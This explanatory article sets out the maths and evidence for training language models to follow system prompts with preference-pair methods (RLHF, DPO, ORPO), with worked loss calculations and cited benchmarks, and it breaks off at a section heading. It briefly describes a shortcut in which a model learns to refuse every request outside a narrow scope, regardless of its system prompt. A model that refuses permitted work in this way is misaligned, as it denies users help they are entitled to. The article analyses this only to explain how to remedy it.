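# Training a Model to Follow Its System Prompt with Preference Pairs (ORPO and Related Methods) Instead of RLHF

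## What is a system prompt, and how are models trained to follow one?

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to set a language model's role, rules or style in one product. The person chatting with the model normally never sees it. Developers need models to follow this text, and the best-known way to train a model to do as people ask is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the model writes replies, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A simpler family of methods needs no scoring model. These methods use pairs of replies to the same input, one that follows the system prompt and one that does not, and train the model to raise the probability of the first relative to the second. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the most widely used of these methods. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO),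 published in 2024, simplifies the procedure further.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an example of what goes wrong without enough training. A system prompt sets up an assistant to write cold emails (unsolicited sales messages) based on the user's description of a product and a prospective customer. If the user does not provide this description, the assistant should repeat its instructions, and it should not take up other topics. The user writes that they cannot work out how to cancel an Apple TV subscription and asks for a cold email to Tim Cook requesting help. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote the email. OpenAI's GPT-4o replied that it was there to help with sales emails and asked for a product and a prospect.

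The Llama reply is polite and harmless, and without a system prompt it would be the better of the two. It fails only because it breaks a rule in the system prompt, which the user cannot see. This makes training a model to follow its system prompt different from teaching it to be generally helpful or safe.

### What developers put in a system prompt

A standard example of a system prompt, also used in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is a single line that sets up a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate. Commercial prompts are longer. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) collected 407 of them from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed, and sorted their words by function. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and protocols, 12% with formatting and style, and only 5% with safety policy. Prompts for chat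 assistants averaged 5,630 words. Among the lines written with special emphasis (NEVER, MUST NOT, CRITICAL), 639 concerned the use of tools and 56 concerned harmful content. The percentages are rough, since an automated check agreed with the sorting on 35 of 48 sampled passages, but the pattern is clear enough to support the paper's comparison of system prompts to configuration files. A configuration, in this sense, is the behaviour that one system prompt asks for, and a model that serves many products has to switch between many configurations.

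Models have trouble following many system prompt rules at once. Mu and colleagues counted an average of 5.1 guardrails, or rules specific enough to pass or fail, in prompts that users had written for their own assistants. They then added between one and twenty simple if-then rules to the prompt of a text adventure game. Every model they tested, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, could follow a few rules, but its pass rate fell towards zero as more were added, even though none of the user messages were designed to trick the model or contradict the prompt.

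Those models date from early 2025, but newer ones still have the same difficulty. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026), a benchmark of 16 models that handle images as well as text, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first place with an overall adherence score of 36.2%. Adding a system message also made the models worse at the task itself, with Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy dropping from 83.1 to 52.4. Size alone did not help either, at least in the Qwen3-VL family, where one measure of adherence fell from 19.1 for the 2-billion-parameter model to 8.4 for the 32-billion one. The benchmark's explanation is that the larger models follow the user better, at the expense of the system message.

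Companies publish rules about whose instructions should take precedence. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply. Such a framework is a target for training, and no code inside the model enforces it. Mu and colleagues describe the system prompt's precedence as "not directly programmed but learned".

A piece of formatting code called a chat template joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Special markers show where each part begins and ends, though in the template published for DeepSeek R1 the system prompt has no marker of its own. The model then continues the sequence from the marker that opens its own turn. The system prompt comes first in the sequence but has no separate channel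 or built-in authority, so any weight the model gives it comes from training.

### Reply probabilities, good examples and pairs

All the training methods discussed below adjust one quantity, the probability that the model gives to a reply. Write $s$ for the system prompt, $x$ for the user's message and $y$ for a reply of $m$ tokens. A language model produces a probability for each possible next token given everything before it, so the probability of the whole reply is a product:

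$$\pi_\theta(y \mid s,x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens of the reply written so far. The letter $\pi$ is reinforcement learning notation for a policy, a rule for choosing actions. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) treat the text so far as the state and picking the next token as the action.

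Products of this kind shrink quickly. If every token has probability 0.9, a reply of 10 tokens has probability 0.35 and a reply of 100 tokens has probability 0.00003, though the model is equally sure of itself at every step of both. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by the length gives the average log-probability per token:

$$\bar{\ell}_\theta(y \mid s,x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s,x,y_{<t})$$

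Both replies in the example score −0.105 on this measure. DPO uses the sum and ORPO uses the average, so they treat long replies differently.

The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect good replies and train the model to make them more probable by minimising $-\bar{\ell}_\theta(y \mid s,x)$. They usually leave the tokens of the system prompt and the user's message out of this loss, a practice called prompt masking. The model still receives those tokens as input, but it isn't trained to predict them. To teach the cold-email assistant by SFT, a developer would train the model on GPT-4o's reply, following its system prompt and user message, along with thousands of similar examples.

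SFT uses no bad examples, and *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) points out that its loss has no term for replies the model should avoid. Probabilities must add up to one, so making the polite refusal more likely makes some other replies less likely, but nothing in the loss ensures that the email to Tim Cook is one of them. The unwanted reply may even become more likely. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, only on the preferred replies in a public set of comparisons, the log-probability of the rejected replies rose along with that of the preferred ones. Both kinds were fluent answers in the same chat style, and the model was learning that style.

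A preference pair adds the missing bad example. It consists of four things:

$$(s,\; x,\; y_w,\; y_l)$$

The subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser", and the two replies are usually called chosen and rejected. In the running example, $s$ is the cold-email prompt, $x$ is the request about Apple TV, $y_w$ is GPT-4o's reply and $y_l$ is Llama's. A person or another language model labels which reply is better, but the label doesn't include how much better it is or why. Most of the mathematical literature uses a single $x$ for everything the model reads before it replies. Writing $s$ separately shows the system prompt explicitly without changing the formulas.

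### RLHF in three steps

RLHF was the first widely used way of learning from such comparisons. The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written replies to about 13,000 prompts, then took three more steps.

Contractors first ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to gather labels, since nine ranked replies yield 36 pairwise comparisons. But the labels were noisy, and two contractors agreed on which of two replies was better about 73% of the time.

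The second step fits a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns one number, $r_\phi(s,x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's own weights. To get from scores to choices, the method borrows the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical formula for paired contests, in which the chance that one contestant beats another depends only on the difference in their strengths:

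$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid s,x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(s,x,y_w)}}{e^{r_\phi(s,x,y_w)} + e^{r_\phi(s,x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(s,x,y_w) - r_\phi(s,x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log\sigma$ of the score difference over all the pairs. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probabilities, and DPO later uses this property. The InstructGPT reward model predicted the preferred reply 69.6% of the time for contractors whose labels it had not seen, not far below the rate at which contractors agreed with each other.

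In the third step the language model itself learns. It receives fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), writes replies and gets a score for each from the reward model. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,x)\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r_\phi(s,x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s,x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s,x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the replies the model writes to prompts drawn from the collection $\mathcal{D}$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the language model taken after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the model in training has moved from that copy, as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own replies, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Without the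 penalty, training would push the model towards any text that gets a high score, including text unlike anything the human labellers compared, where the scores mean little. The penalty also keeps the replies varied.

Choosing words is not a differentiable step, so this stage calls for reinforcement learning, and the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). The InstructGPT set-up was complex. It used four networks (the model in training, a frozen copy of it, the reward model and a network that estimates expected reward), and the model had to keep generating new text throughout training. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. According to Lambert, by 2026 RLHF had become one of several methods used to train leading models, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

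Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers. That single set of preferences applied everywhere, whereas a model that follows system prompts has to meet a standard that changes from one deployment to the next.

### DPO: the same objective without the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to optimize the same objective without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They start from the known result that, for any given reward $r$, the best policy is the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with each reply's probability reweighted in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. This relation can also be solved for the reward under which a given policy $\pi_\theta$ is best, which is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus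 a quantity that depends only on the prompt.

That extra quantity is impractical to compute, because it sums over every possible reply. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so the quantity cancels. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that the two language models can supply. Putting it in place of the reward model's scores gives the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

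$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid s,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid s,x)} \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid s,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid s,x)}\right)$$

As before, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its frozen copy, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected replies, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the frozen copy. The first fraction measures how much more likely the chosen reply has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected reply. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the polite refusal by 2 and lowered that of the email to Tim Cook by 3, the bracket is 0.5 and the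 loss is about 0.47. A pair changes the weights most when the model still ranks its replies in the wrong order, and very little once the model ranks them correctly by a wide margin.

The language model, measured against its frozen copy, serves as the reward model, and a single round of training on a fixed file of pairs replaces the last two steps of RLHF. A weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so it can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further. Lambert notes that this often happens in practice. ORPO's loss also includes an SFT term on the chosen reply, and ORPO needs no frozen copy.

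Every formula above treats the system prompt $s$ as additional input text alongside $x$. Each pair compares two replies under one system prompt, and no term in the loss compares one system prompt with another. A model could therefore get the cold-email pair right, and lower the loss, by learning to refuse any request unrelated to business, regardless of the system prompt. RLHF has the same problem because its reward model learns from the same comparisons. This leaves open whether labelled pairs alone can teach a model to change its behaviour when the system prompt changes.

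## How does the ORPO loss push a model toward the better reply?

ORPO trains a model on preference pairs in a single run. Its loss combines ordinary SFT on the chosen reply with a penalty that shrinks as the chosen reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Hong and colleagues published the method in March 2024 and designed it to address the OPT-350M result described earlier, in which SFT on the chosen replies alone also made the rejected replies more probable, at times during training even more probable than the chosen ones. The replies came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons.

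This can happen because the two replies compete directly only where they first differ. In the cold-email example, the chosen reply opens with an offer to help with sales emails and the rejected one with a subject line. Every later token of the rejected reply follows that subject line, which the chosen replies don't contain. The SFT loss doesn't include those later tokens, so their probabilities depend on how the model generalises.

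Hong and colleagues based their remedy on unlikelihood training, an older technique that adds a term to the loss to lower the probability of unwanted tokens, such as words the model has just repeated. That technique needs a list of tokens to discourage. ORPO uses the rejected reply in place of that list, so the penalty adapts to each prompt.

### The loss

ORPO starts from the average log-probability per token, $\bar{\ell}_\theta$, and turns it back into a number between 0 and 1:

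$$P_\theta(y\mid s,x) = \exp\big(\bar{\ell}_\theta(y\mid s,x)\big) = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{m}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s,x,y_{<t})\Big)^{1/m}$$

$P$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Every token in the earlier example has a probability of 0.9, so the short and long replies both have a $P$ of 0.9.

The next step converts $P$ into odds, as a bookmaker would:

$$\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y\mid s,x) = \frac{P_\theta(y\mid s,x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid s,x)}$$

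A $P$ of 0.5 gives odds of 1, a $P$ of 0.75 gives 3, and a $P$ of 0.9 gives 9. Dividing the odds of the chosen reply by those of the rejected reply and taking the logarithm gives the log odds ratio:

$$z = \log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid s,x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid s,x)}$$

It is positive when the model favours the chosen reply and negative when it favours the rejected one. The full loss for one pair is

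$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \underbrace{-\,\bar{\ell}_\theta(y_w\mid s,x)}_{\text{SFT on the chosen reply}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\big(-\log\sigma(z)\big)}_{\text{odds-ratio penalty}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight that the developer sets. The penalty has the same form as the reward model's loss and the DPO loss. All three apply $-\log\sigma$ to a difference between two scores, and in ORPO the score is the log of the odds.

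Coin tosses give an intuitive reading of the penalty. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability $P_w$ (the $P$ of the chosen reply) and another with probability $P_l$ (the $P$ of the rejected one), and someone tosses both until exactly one shows heads. The chance that it is the first coin is

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{P_w(1-P_l)}{P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)}$$

and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that chance. It equals $\log 2$, or 0.69, when the replies are equally probable. It approaches zero as the chosen reply pulls ahead, and it grows without limit as the rejected one does.

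The comparison to odds is only an analogy, because $P$ isn't the probability of any event. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that, after normalizing by length, $P$ is no longer strictly a probability. Hong and colleagues describe odds of $k$ as meaning that the model is $k$ times more likely to write the reply than not to write it, but that would be true if $P$ were the probability of the whole reply.

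Without the division by length, using odds instead of probabilities would make almost no difference. For example, two replies of 50 tokens each might have average log-probabilities of −1.0 and −0.8. The first has a whole-reply probability of about $2\times10^{-22}$. One minus that number is almost exactly 1, so the reply's odds are almost equal to its probability. The same is true of the second reply, so the odds ratio is almost equal to the ratio of the two probabilities, and its logarithm is about −10. With length normalisation, the log odds ratio is −0.338.

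Length normalisation makes ORPO less sensitive to small violations, which are common with system prompts. Suppose two 200-token replies are identical except for a five-token phrase that breaks a rule, and training has made each of the five correct tokens more probable than its counterpart by 2 units of log-probability. The sums differ by 10, but the averages differ by only 0.05. If the average log-probability is around −1.0, ORPO's penalty has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.65. The DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$ would have fallen to 0.31, assuming the frozen copy gave the two replies equal probability. ORPO's penalty therefore responds much more strongly to a violation that runs through a whole reply, such as a missing persona, than to one forbidden phrase in a long answer.

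### A worked example

In the cold-email pair, the chosen reply asks for a product and a prospect, and the rejected reply is the email to Tim Cook. Suppose that before training, the model gives the rejected reply a slightly higher average log-probability, −0.8 against −1.0 for the chosen reply. After training, the rejected reply falls to −1.5 and the chosen reply rises to −0.5. These numbers are invented, but their size is realistic.

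| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, chosen | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Average log-probability, rejected | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| $P$, chosen | 0.368 | 0.607 |
| $P$, rejected | 0.449 | 0.223 |
| Odds, chosen | 0.582 | 1.541 |
| Odds, rejected | 0.816 | 0.287 |
| Log odds ratio $z$ | −0.338 | 1.680 |
| Penalty $-\log\sigma(z)$ | 0.876 | 0.171 |
| Total loss with $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.088 | 0.517 |

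The total loss falls by 0.571. The SFT term contributes 0.5 of this and the penalty only 0.071, even though the penalty itself has dropped by four fifths. With $\lambda = 1$, the total would fall from 1.876 to 0.671, and the penalty would account for more than half of the drop.

The example also shows that ORPO's SFT term protects the chosen reply only if $\lambda$ is small enough. Otherwise, the loss can allow both replies to become less likely, the weakness of DPO described in the previous section. Suppose training instead moved the chosen reply from −1.0 to −1.2 and the rejected one from −0.8 to −3.0. The penalty would fall to 0.115, while the SFT term would rise to 1.2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total loss would rise from 1.088 to 1.211, so training would not favor this change. With $\lambda = 1$, the total would fall from 1.876 to 1.315, so it would.

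### The gradient and its sign

The gradient of the loss shows how hard a pair pushes on each reply. It takes two steps to derive. Writing $\mathrm{OR}$ for the odds ratio, so that $z = \log \mathrm{OR}$, the penalty changes with $z$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dz}\big(-\log\sigma(z)\big) = -\big(1-\sigma(z)\big) = -\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{OR}}$$

The log odds of a reply are $\log P - \log(1-P)$. Differentiating with respect to the model's weights gives

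$$\nabla_\theta \log\frac{P}{1-P} = \nabla_\theta\log P + \frac{P}{1-P}\,\nabla_\theta\log P = \frac{\nabla_\theta\log P}{1-P}$$

Multiplying the two results gives the gradient of the penalty:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}} = -\,\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{OR}}\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta\log P_w}{1-P_w}-\frac{\nabla_\theta\log P_l}{1-P_l}\right]$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the minus sign means that training raises $P_w$ and lowers $P_l$. Hong and colleagues omit this sign in the first version of their paper and in the conference version of November 2024, because they differentiate $\log\sigma$ where the loss has $-\log\sigma$. A model trained with their formula as written would learn to prefer the rejected reply. The error makes no difference in practice, since training software differentiates the loss directly. Gorbatovski and colleagues give the formula with the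 correct sign.

The fraction in front of the bracket controls how strongly each pair affects training. In the example, it falls from 0.58 before training to 0.16 afterwards, so a pair has less influence once the model ranks it correctly, as in DPO.

The factors $1/(1-P)$ inside the bracket are specific to ORPO. They amplify the gradient more when the likelihood $P$ is high, rising from 1.1 when $P$ is 0.1 to 2 when $P$ is 0.5 and 10 when $P$ is 0.9. The first version of the paper mistakenly says that they amplify it when the likelihood is low. The conference version corrects "low" to "high", which also fits the paper's next statement that the model adapts faster to the chosen replies as their likelihood rises.

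Even the corrected remark needs a qualification for the chosen reply. The throttle shrinks as $P_w$ grows, and multiplying it out shows how much of the amplification survives. The penalty pushes $\log P_w$ up with strength

$$\frac{P_l}{P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)}$$

and pushes $\log P_l$ down with strength

$$\frac{P_l\,(1-P_w)}{(1-P_l)\,\big[P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\big]}$$

As $P_w$ approaches 1, the upward push settles at $P_l/(1-P_l)$, because the factor $1/(1-P_w)$ grows while the weight shared by both pushes shrinks, and the two effects cancel. They don't cancel for the rejected reply when the model is nearly certain to write it. With a $P_l$ of 0.9 and a $P_w$ of 0.3, for example, the downward push is 9.5 and the upward push is only 1.4. In pairs made for system prompts, this is most likely to happen when the rejected reply is a stock phrase that the model tends to produce but the configuration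 forbids, such as a standard refusal.

In the worked example the forces are more even. Before training, the penalty pushes the polite reply up with a strength of 0.92 and the email down with a strength of 1.06. The SFT term pushes the polite reply up with a strength of 1, regardless of how the model ranks the two replies. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the combined upward push is 1.09 and the downward push is 0.11, a ratio of ten to one, so ORPO at this setting is mostly SFT.

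### Why use odds instead of probabilities?

A simpler penalty would use the ratio of the two values of $P$ instead of the odds ratio. Hong and colleagues argue against it. With either ratio inside $-\log\sigma$, the loss is small only when the logarithm of the ratio is large, and a given pair of probabilities usually produces a larger log odds ratio than log probability ratio. A model trained on the probability ratio therefore has to push the probabilities of the two replies further apart to reach the same low loss. During SFT, when the model is still learning how to answer, this extra suppression of the worse reply could damage its fluency.

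Suppose the chosen reply has a $P$ of 0.5 and the target penalty is 0.127, which requires a value of 2 inside the sigmoid. If the loss uses the odds ratio, the rejected reply's $P$ has to fall to 0.119. If it uses the plain ratio of the two $P$ values, the rejected reply's $P$ has to fall to 0.068. Multiplying the log of the plain ratio by a $\beta$ of 0.2, a DPO-style scaling that Hong and colleagues include in their comparison, lowers the required $P$ to 0.00002.

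To show that the difference is general, *ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model* samples 50,000 pairs of probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and plots the log odds ratio and log probability ratio of each pair. The log odds ratios spread out much more widely. Their standard deviation, calculated from the distributions, is 2.57, compared with 1.41 for the log probability ratios and 0.28 when those are multiplied by $\beta = 0.2$.

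The simulation's weakness is its assumption that all values of $P$ are equally likely. Half of the simulated replies have a $P$ above 0.5, and odds differ most from probabilities when $P$ is near 1, where the odds approach infinity. In Hong and colleagues' plots of SFT and ORPO runs, the average log-probabilities lie mostly between −2.5 and −0.9, which puts $P$ between about 0.08 and 0.41. In that range, a small change in $\log P$ changes the log odds by only 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. The advantage they describe is real, but much smaller for such replies than in the simulation. It should be larger for text the model wrote itself, which usually has a higher $P$.

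There is also a simpler way to get a wider spread, which is to multiply the log probability ratio by a number above 1. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, show that the odds do roughly this. They prove that ORPO's penalty is never larger than

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{1-P_l}\,\big(\log P_w-\log P_l\big)\right)$$

when the chosen reply is the more probable one, and that the two expressions nearly coincide when the replies are close in probability. In the worked example before training, the multiplier is 1.81 and the approximation gives −0.363, against a true log odds ratio of −0.338. After training it gives 1.29 against 1.68, so it is rough once the replies are far apart. On this account ORPO resembles a length-normalised DPO without the frozen copy, in which each pair sets its own $\beta$ according to how probable the rejected reply is.

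Hong and colleagues compared the two ratios on a real model, training it on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4, once with each ratio and otherwise identical settings. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of the rejected replies quickly fell below −4, which means a typical token probability under 2%. With the odds ratio, it fell that far only after the model had begun to overfit. This supports the claim that the probability ratio suppresses rejected replies more strongly. It doesn't show that the resulting model answers worse, because they report only log-probabilities for this comparison, and settings that suit one ratio may not suit the other.

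Later comparisons found little benefit to answer quality from using odds. Simple preference optimization (SimPO), a close relative of ORPO, uses the plain length-normalised ratio and a fixed margin. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the two methods separately, starting each from a model already trained with SFT and leaving the SFT term out of ORPO. On mathematics problems with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the odds version averaged 32.8% correct and SimPO 31.5%. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4o rated SimPO's output above the reference summary 91.6% of the time and the odds version's 90.2%. Across all their experiments, they found no consistent difference between scores based on odds and scores based on a ratio to a reference model.

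Those runs don't quite settle the matter, since Hong and colleagues recommend odds specifically for training that includes SFT. Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing that case when they compared ORPO with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a loss with an SFT term and a plain ratio of whole-reply probabilities. After one pass through the data, CPO won 31.9% of comparisons on a chat benchmark and ORPO won 22.9%. But CPO, unlike ORPO, does not normalise by length, and the starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, was already a finished chat model. The odds seem to be a workable way to scale the penalty automatically, but there is no good evidence that ORPO depends on them.

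### Setting λ

The weight $\lambda$ matters more. Hong and colleagues used small values for their main models: 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama 2 7B and 0.25 for Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. In an ablation, they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of $\lambda$ and tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the chosen replies became more probable, the rejected ones did not become less probable, and the two stayed close together, as the ten-to-one ratio of forces in the worked example would suggest. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the chosen replies became more probable and the rejected ones less. With $\lambda = 1.0$, both became less probable, the rejected ones more so, as in the hypothetical case above where widening the gap lowers the loss even though the chosen reply becomes less probable.

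The same weight can have a different effect on another model. When OPT-350M was trained on HH-RLHF with $\lambda = 1.0$, the probability of the rejected replies fell, while that of the chosen replies rose about as it had under plain SFT. The weight at which the penalty starts to lower the probability of good replies therefore depends on the model and the data, and a developer can find it only by logging both probabilities during training.

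Hong and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions graded by GPT-4, to compare Mistral models trained with $\lambda$ set to 0.1 and 1.0. The model with the higher weight did worse on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, where answers are right or wrong, and better on roleplay, the humanities and open-ended science questions. They suggest that a large $\lambda$ makes the model adapt too closely to the chosen replies in its training data. MT-Bench measures general chat ability, so extending this result to system prompts is a guess, but a high weight may help a model keep a persona and make it worse at following output formats and tool rules, which take up most of a commercial prompt.

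Gorbatovski and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 on Llama 3.1 8B and got the best results at 1.0. Their benchmarks were mostly open-ended requests, so this agrees with the MT-Bench pattern. A higher weight might work better still, because they didn't try any above 1.0.

They then questioned whether the SFT term belongs in the loss at all. Expanding the fraction from the coin example gives

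$$-\log\sigma(z) = -\log P_w - \log(1-P_l) + \log\big[P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the SFT loss, so the penalty already contains it, and they reasoned that adding it again might be redundant. This doesn't follow from the algebra alone, because the last term partly offsets the first. The penalty depends only on the gap between the two log odds, so it cannot keep the chosen reply probable by itself.

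Their experiment was more persuasive. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and adjusts the win rate for length. The model trained with SFT alone won 6.7% of comparisons, and the one trained with the original one-stage ORPO won 14.8%. Running SFT first and then training on the penalty without the SFT term raised this to 24.1%. Following SFT with the full ORPO loss gave only 13.4%, so the extra SFT alone does not explain the gain. One possible explanation is that the SFT term applies at full strength even to pairs the model already ranks correctly, while the penalty acts mainly on the others.

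The same group added a second control, a factor $\beta$ that multiplies the log odds ratio inside the sigmoid. With a lower $\beta$, a pair keeps its influence until the gap between the replies is wider. After a separate SFT stage, tuning $\beta$ raised the 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.5 points, and the best value was 0.5. This setting favors more contrast between the replies, whereas Hong and colleagues wanted less during SFT. Some training software calls $\lambda$ "beta", so the two are easy to confuse.

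### What ORPO saves in computing

For each pair, DPO runs both replies through the model in training and through the frozen copy, which makes four forward passes. ORPO has no frozen copy, so it needs only two passes. It also saves the memory the copy would use, about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter.

Hong and colleagues timed ORPO and DPO on Mistral 7B with two Nvidia A100 GPUs. One pass through UltraFeedback took 12.6 hours with DPO and 5.5 hours with ORPO, or 56% less time. ORPO could process four pairs at a time on each GPU, while DPO could process only one. The timing leaves out the SFT run that normally precedes DPO, so the difference would be larger for a developer who starts from a raw model.

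Fewer forward passes explain only part of this difference. Both methods also run backward passes, which compute the gradient and take roughly twice as much compute as forward passes, but only through the model being trained. If a forward pass is one unit of compute, DPO needs eight units per pair and ORPO six, a saving of a quarter. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the larger batches that the freed memory allows, so it would shrink on hardware with memory to spare. DPO users can also reduce the difference by computing and storing the frozen copy's log-probabilities before training.

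Training time also depends on the number of passes through the data. Hong and colleagues trained their main Mistral models with ORPO for a single pass. For Llama 2 and Phi-2, they allowed up to ten passes with ORPO and three with DPO, and kept the best checkpoint. At the speeds they measured on Mistral, ten passes of ORPO would take 55 hours and three passes of DPO would take 38. A developer who runs SFT separately, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did, loses the single-stage procedure but keeps the saving in memory.

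The model also has to read the whole system prompt in every pass. Hong and colleagues discarded examples whose prompts exceeded 1,024 tokens and cut the total input to 2,048 tokens for UltraFeedback. The commercial chat prompts described in the previous section are several times longer. At that length, most of the computation goes into reading the system prompt and memory runs out sooner, so dropping the frozen copy could matter more than it did in these timings.

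## How can a pair teach the system prompt rather than one fixed preference?

A preference pair teaches a model to follow its system prompt only if the model needs the prompt to identify the preferred reply. The cold-email pair alone does not meet this condition, because a model can get it right by refusing everything unrelated to business. If a whole training set favours one kind of reply, such as the cautious one, a model can bring the loss close to zero by always preferring that kind.

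Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, found a model taking this kind of shortcut with images. They used DPO to train Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The two models scored about the same on MMHalBench, which tests for invented details in answers about images, so the images had added little to what the model learned from DPO. Wang and colleagues call this an unconditional preference and warn that DPO may ignore other parts of an input in the same way. The problem may be milder for system prompts, because language models process text more readily than images, but the loss does not prevent it.

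### Using each pair twice

The remedy is to use the same two replies twice, with opposite labels. Let $s_1$ be one system prompt and $s_0$ its opposite, and let A be the reply that $s_1$ asks for and B the reply that $s_0$ asks for. The training set then contains both

$$(s_1,\; x,\; A \succ B) \quad\text{and}\quad (s_0,\; x,\; B \succ A)$$

In the running example, $s_1$ is the cold-email prompt, and $s_0$ could set up a general assistant that writes whatever the user asks for. GPT-4o's polite refusal is preferred under $s_1$, and Llama's email to Tim Cook is preferred under $s_0$. The user's message and the two replies are the same in both copies, so only the system prompt predicts which reply is preferred.

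A pair can teach the system prompt when the preference depends on circumstances, as many preferences do. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. The best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, so a preference between two such answers is not basic. Pitis and colleagues suggest that unstated circumstances help explain why human labellers agree on only about 65% of comparisons in some studies.

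Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which every preference has a partner with a different context and the opposite label. A scorer that ignores the context gets exactly half of them right. In an earlier dataset, people's preferences were mostly the same with or without the context, so a model could do well by ignoring it. Existing models tested as judges of the new pairs benefited from the added context but sometimes failed to take full account of it. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that the researchers fine-tuned on such pairs did better than GPT-4 Turbo and the ten times larger Llama 3 70B.

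### The floor at 0.693

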